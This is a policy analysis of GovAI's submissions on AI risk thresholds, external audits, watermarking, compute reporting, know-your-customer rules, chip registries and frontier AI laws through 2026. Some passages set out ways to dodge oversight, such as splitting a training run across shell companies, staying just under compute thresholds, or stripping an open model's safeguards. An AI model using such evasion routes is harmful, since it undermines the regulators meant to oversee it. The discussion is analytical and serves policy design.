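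An invented example shows how sensitive the results can be to the inputs. Suppose five groups a year would attempt an attack with a model's help, each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a group that gets past them becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to succeed. The added risk is 5 × 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.001, or exactly 0.1%. If there are ten groups, the risk doubles to 0.2% and the model fails the check. These inputs are hard to estimate because terrorists adapt, and nobody has records of their use of chatbots comparable to the failure records nuclear engineers have for valves and pumps.

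In 2023, NIST noted that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. Estimates can also go out of date quickly. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers. Less than a year later, in May 2025, Anthropic had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold for such weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model under stricter safeguards.

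Numerical estimates are probably most useful for comparing options and for showing critics a developer's assumptions. They are much less convincing as proof that a model falls below a limit as low as 0.1%. A developer whose plausible estimates range from 0.01% to 1% has not shown that it meets the limit, and a sensible version of the scheme would require it to add safeguards or wait.

### Outside scrutiny, and what other groups asked for

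Because developers make these judgements about their own products, the GovAI response also asked NIST for standards on external scrutiny. Outsiders can notice things about a model that its developer missed, and developers who know that someone will check have more reason to test properly and act on the results. Under the response's six conditions, scrutineers need enough access to the model, a searching attitude, independence, resources and expertise, and their effort should be in proportion to the risk. The response also called for outsiders to examine a developer's decision-making and the applications that others build on its models, as well as the models.

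The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, answered the same request. In its summary of the *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, IAPS named four of the same conditions: access, independence, expertise and resources. It also wanted guidance on threat modelling and plans for responding to incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave NIST comments on red-teaming, the definition and handling of incidents, and risk management. Any action NIST took on these subjects could therefore reflect advice from more than one group. The second check on releases is more distinctive, since none of the seven recommendations in the IAPS summary involves comparing a risk estimate with a set limit.

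The executive order also called for work on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made by AI. GovAI's submission recommended two complementary techniques, provenance tags and watermarks. A provenance tag uses cryptography to record a file's origin in its metadata. It suits people who want to prove something is authentic, such as a journalist with a photograph, but a screenshot removes it, and plain text usually has no metadata to hold it. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people cannot perceive.

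The authors considered watermarks reasonably mature for images, audio and video, but much harder to apply to text and easier to remove from it. They guessed that companies held back from using watermarks partly for fear of a competitive disadvantage. They cited research on the limits of watermarking but still expected it to work well enough to be worthwhile. That seems reasonable for ordinary users who don't try to hide where an image came from, but it is less reassuring about determined propagandists, who can turn to an open model and strip out its safeguards.

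### The generative AI profile

In spring 2024, NIST released a draft of its companion for generative AI, called a profile, which listed twelve risks and hundreds of suggested actions. Murray and colleagues replied in May that the list was too long to act on without some order. They wanted NIST to mark each action as core or non-core, and to sort the actions by the developer's experience and the maturity of the technology needed. Their examples of techniques that might need further development included watermarking, which three of them had viewed less cautiously in February.

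NIST published the final profile that July. Its tables label each action by the risks it addresses and the people it concerns, but not by importance or maturity.

Murray and colleagues had also suggested grouping the twelve risks, and one of their three schemes separated malicious users, other users and the wider AI ecosystem. In a footnote to the final profile, NIST offered a similar division into technical faults, misuse by humans, and risks to the ecosystem or society. NIST said it had drawn this partly from an international scientific report on AI safety, so the resemblance is not good evidence of GovAI's influence.

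They had proposed six additional risks: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. The final list still has twelve entries, none of which is from the six. NIST mentions some of them elsewhere in the text, including effects on labour markets and the danger that many employers or lenders will rely on the same flawed model. But it limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and excluded speculative ones from future systems, which probably explains why loss of control is missing. That choice is defensible for a guide to current products, but it means the profile will tend to cover a new danger only after somebody has demonstrated it.

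The comments on actions fared better, at least in the Govern function:

- **Thresholds for release.** The draft had included minimum thresholds for approving a deployment, and Murray and colleagues wanted them to be more prominent. NIST moved them to the part of the profile on risk tolerance. The same part includes a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Whistleblowers.** The draft only told organisations to add generative AI to their existing policies. The final version calls for mechanisms to protect staff who report a breach of the law or a well-substantiated danger to the public.
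- **External checks.** In an action on public feedback exercises, NIST changed "independent external audits" to "independent external evaluations". Another action calls for independent assessments in proportion to the risk. This is close to what GovAI's researchers wanted, but an evaluation of a model need not include the developer's governance.
- **Senior oversight.** Murray and colleagues wanted a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. The final action on oversight lists senior leadership, legal and compliance teams as examples, and neither of those two.

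The profile also refers organisations to incident databases, as Schuett and Anderljung had suggested for the main framework two years earlier.

### The framework in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but this did not in itself withdraw the profile. The main framework never depended on the order, because Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A revision limited to those subjects would not change the text on catastrophic risk and misuse.

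Both documents are voluntary, though some laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits. NIST promised to formally review the main framework by 2028, so as of December 2026 the review is not overdue. Schuett and Anderljung had suggested two years, which would have meant a review by January 2025.

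## Legal duties for frontier developers and sellers of computing power

NIST can't make anyone follow its framework. In their July 2023 response on national priorities, Schuett and three other GovAI researchers asked the White House for binding rules on frontier models. They thought the next generation of foundation models was likely enough to have dangerous capabilities that regulation was warranted. A model might learn to manipulate people, find weaknesses in software or help design biological weapons, and its developers might not foresee this. The researchers also worried that, because many products run on a few underlying models, an ordinary fault in one could quickly affect the whole economy.

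They called self-regulation and civil liability important but insufficient. They gave no reasons but referred readers to their longer paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Relying on liability has clear drawbacks. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth £2 billion causes £10 billion of damage, the victims go £8 billion short, and the owners had little financial reason to prevent that part of the loss. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. Blame is also hard to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product.

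The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supplied some of the missing argument on self-regulation in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It thought it naive to expect voluntary agreements to be enough in the long term. The turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023 had shown that the people who make such promises can suddenly lose their jobs, and the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. It was also unclear what power ministers had to make a company withdraw a very risky model after releasing it.

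### Five duties and a possible licence

Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to require five things of frontier developers:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would test for dangerous capabilities and for whether people can control the model.
- **Outside experts.** External scrutiny would make the assessments more rigorous and the developer more accountable to the public.
- **Shared rules for deployment.** The assessed risk would decide whether and how a developer releases a model. The options run from unrestricted release to no release until the risk falls, with many models somewhere between, for example with limits on how they respond to risky instructions.
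- **Monitoring after release.** People find new ways to get more out of an existing model. If they discover something significant, the developer would repeat the assessment and update the safeguards.
- **Cybersecurity.** Developers would comply with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, adapted to their industry.

The word "shared" in the third duty is important because a company that writes its own deployment rules can loosen them when a competitor gets ahead, whereas common rules would bind both companies.

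Regulators would also need to know much more about what developers were doing. The researchers suggested disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

The researchers were much less sure about licences. A licensing scheme would make developers wait for permission to release a model, whereas under the five duties alone they could release it once they had met those duties, and a regulator who disagreed would have to step in. The researchers thought that releasing frontier models, and potentially developing them, might need a licence one day. But they did not know whether the next generation would warrant one, and said the five duties might be sufficient. They warned that licensing would stifle innovation if it were too strict and fall behind the technology if it were too slow, but still wanted policymakers to consider it seriously.

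A licence to develop a model would be the harder of the two to run, because the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Compute is one of the few things the regulator could measure at that stage.

### Reporting, customer checks and a chip registry

Schuett and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating AI through computing power: records of who uses it show who is building what, control over it lets a government influence who gets which capabilities, and an authority can cut off a developer that is training an excessively dangerous system. They proposed several measures, describing most of them in a few sentences, and said little about how people might get round them.

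Developers would report training runs above an unspecified threshold. The government could begin with a voluntary pilot involving companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies would share capability test results and information about their compute before and during training and deployment. They could also give a government body direct access to a model shortly before its release.

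A developer could stay just under the threshold, or describe one long run as several short ones. A sensible rule would add up all the compute that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one is harder to deal with, because it can transfer a good deal of ability using little compute. A developer acting in bad faith could also fail to report.

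Know Your Customer (KYC) rules would help to catch that last group. Like banks, companies that sell compute would have to identify their very large customers. The joint response to the UK's Future of Compute Review had recommended both reporting and KYC a few months earlier. The US version would cover American cloud providers and foreign companies whose chips depend on US technology. As a first step, providers could make non-invasive checks for suspicious activity, such as unusually large transfers of data to China.

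An invented example shows what a seller would see. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then 10,000 chips would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

A provider would easily notice a customer who rents 10,000 chips for most of a year. But if the customer rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers, through ten shell companies, each order looks far more ordinary. Splitting a training run this way slows it down, because the chips constantly have to exchange results, but nobody would notice the split unless an authority pooled the providers' records. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules also don't apply to a company that trains on its own machines, as Google does, so reporting would have to cover the largest developers.

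The researchers also wanted review requirements to grow with compute, under the slogan "more compute, more responsibility". Heim and Anderljung had suggested such tiers for publicly funded academic projects in 2022. The 2023 version would apply to companies, which have more money at stake and therefore more reason to design training runs to avoid the thresholds.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the researchers feared that Chinese developers would get the chips through smugglers. They therefore suggested a chip registry with random checks on how buyers use the chips. They also wanted a larger budget and better tools for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls.

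The registry would presumably record who holds each chip and where. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask to see them. Suppose a buyer has registered 1,000 chips and secretly sold 50. If inspectors check 20, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one missing, and if they check 50, the chance is about 93%. So BIS would not need to inspect every chip, but it would need staff in many countries, which helps explain the request for money.

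These figures assume that the buyer cannot produce a convincing substitute for a missing chip and is still in business when the inspectors arrive. A smuggler using a shell company can close the company before then. Even if inspectors find every chip in place, the owner may be renting the chips to a Chinese developer over the internet. To detect that, inspectors would need the customer records that KYC produces.

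### Is compute a good enough measure?

Critics of these rules object that compute is a poor measure of risk. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that first took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, well under the original threshold. New techniques can also improve a model after training.

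Schuett and colleagues thought that regulatory burdens should depend on capabilities, and they treated compute only as a useful proxy. The Lords committee took a similar view. It considered choosing which models to test by their size, compute, cost, general capability or specific dangerous capabilities, but thought none of these was a perfect predictor. It said capability was probably the most important factor and the hardest to measure, and that a changing combination of factors might work best.

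Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so compute is a reasonable way to choose which models a regulator examines first. But low compute is a bad reason to clear a model, and any rule that relies on compute needs some way to cover dangerous models that used little of it.

### "Democratizing AI" and open models

People who favour releasing model weights often say that this democratises AI. Schuett and colleagues replied that supporting democratisation does not commit anyone to open-sourcing frontier models. They conceded that open release lets the wider AI community evaluate a model and takes some influence over the future of AI away from large technology companies.

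They worried that anyone with the right technical background, such as a computer science graduate student, can remove an open model's safety restrictions and optimise it for malicious use. Open release is also irreversible, so it fits badly with the fourth of the five duties. A developer that learns something alarming about an open model cannot update the copies already released.

For these researchers, democratising AI ultimately meant distributing its benefits widely and fairly. They thought people should have easy access to safe and useful tools, and that the profits should not all go to a few leading companies. They also thought different groups should have a say in how to share those profits, how much risk is acceptable in a release, and who governs AI.

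This is persuasive as a point about the word, but it lacks detail as a programme because the researchers did not say who would redistribute the profits or how the public would be represented. A company can release a model's weights immediately, while the alternative depends on institutions that do not yet exist. Until they do, keeping a model closed leaves the decisions with the company.

Closed models can also be stolen or leaked. The Lords committee noted that hackers, spies and disgruntled employees had all breached well-protected systems. After someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on the message board 4chan, users reportedly turned it into chatbots that produced hate speech within two weeks. The committee thought a complete ban on highly capable open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after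 release, and to review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that he would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen in their current state, but that he was concerned about the next generation. The GovAI researchers took a similar position, which focused on frontier models and left academics free to publish ordinary ones. The objection that such rules would harm open research is therefore strongest when the threshold for applying them is low.

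### The House of Lords inquiry

The committee's inquiry page, *Large language models*, gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for evidence. There is no sign that GovAI sent any. The witness list in the final report does not include GovAI or any of the four researchers who wrote to the White House. It lists a submission from "AI Governance", but nothing there connects that name with GovAI. One number in the series of 120 submissions, LLM0012, is missing. It may belong to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that is marked in the list as having sent written evidence but has no number.

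The committee still cited a GovAI paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in a footnote for the point that nobody can undo an open release. The paper was one of several hundred published sources.

The committee disagreed with the GovAI researchers about priorities. It said the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety, and that this would not produce the commercial and academic strength that long-term leadership in safety depends on. It wanted ethicists and social scientists to advise the AI Safety Institute alongside security experts. It judged that catastrophes killing thousands of people in the UK were unlikely within three years, but did not rule them out.

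Some of this criticism applies to Schuett and colleagues. They began with existing harms, such as racist outputs and deepfake pornography, but aimed their five duties at severe threats to public safety, though they said that other AI systems needed regulation too.

The committee also warned about regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. It called the risk "real and growing". Companies might lobby for rules that keep out competitors, or officials without technical knowledge might come to depend on a small group of industry experts. The committee recommended that departments measure how new rules affect competition, invite outsiders to attack their policies, train their own staff and publish proposed technical standards for consultation.

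Schuett and colleagues mentioned the danger of overregulation but not of regulatory capture, and their proposed pilot would have given three leading companies an early chance to shape what regulators measure. High thresholds partly address this danger, because if a rule covers only a handful of very large developers, a start-up has no compliance costs until it is nearly that large. Licences are more worrying, because an incumbent gains directly when a regulator refuses or delays a rival's licence. The people who warned the committee also had interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, which spoke of a "government-protected cartel", invests in AI start-ups.

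Although the committee had doubts about the focus on safety, it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, with powers to suspend a release and to order a recall. It opposed extensive legislation aimed solely at language models because the technology was too new. The GovAI researchers had not gone that far in July 2023 because they were undecided about licences. Ministers were more cautious, saying in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) that they had already empowered existing regulators to address AI risks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a book chapter by GovAI researchers, describes Britain as less cautious in its policy than the EU but more willing than the US to address risks.

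GovAI's lists include no evidence to other parliamentary inquiries and no feedback to the EU. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice, but this role involved helping to turn the views of hundreds of participants into a text, rather than arguing for a position as a respondent to a consultation would. The code therefore doesn't show what GovAI would have recommended.

### The law in December 2026

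| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if mainly on biological sequence data | Report training, security measures and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, in this respect since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
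| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
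| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

President Biden's order of October 2023 came less than four months after the reporting proposal and was the closest match for it. BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order. An order from the last days of Trump's first term had already called for cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, so the idea of KYC was in government before the GovAI researchers recommended it. The Commerce Department proposed a KYC rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

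The EU's Act comes closest to the five duties as a whole. Its threshold is a tenth of the American one, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which partly answers the objection about compute. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The American states rely more on disclosure. The Paypers, a payments and financial technology news service, reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026 that fines in New York will reach $1 million for a first violation. New York and California have reduced the burden on start-ups by limiting their laws' main duties to very large companies. But each developer writes its own safety framework, so the laws do not set the shared deployment rules that Schuett and colleagues wanted. Illinois has gone furthest on outside scrutiny. It is the first state to require annual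 independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026.

None of the laws in the table creates a chip registry or a formal licence, but in practice the US government began to control some releases in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these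 events.

This is quite different from the licence the four researchers had in mind. They worried about how to design a balanced scheme, which suggests they expected published criteria that a developer could try to meet. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework.
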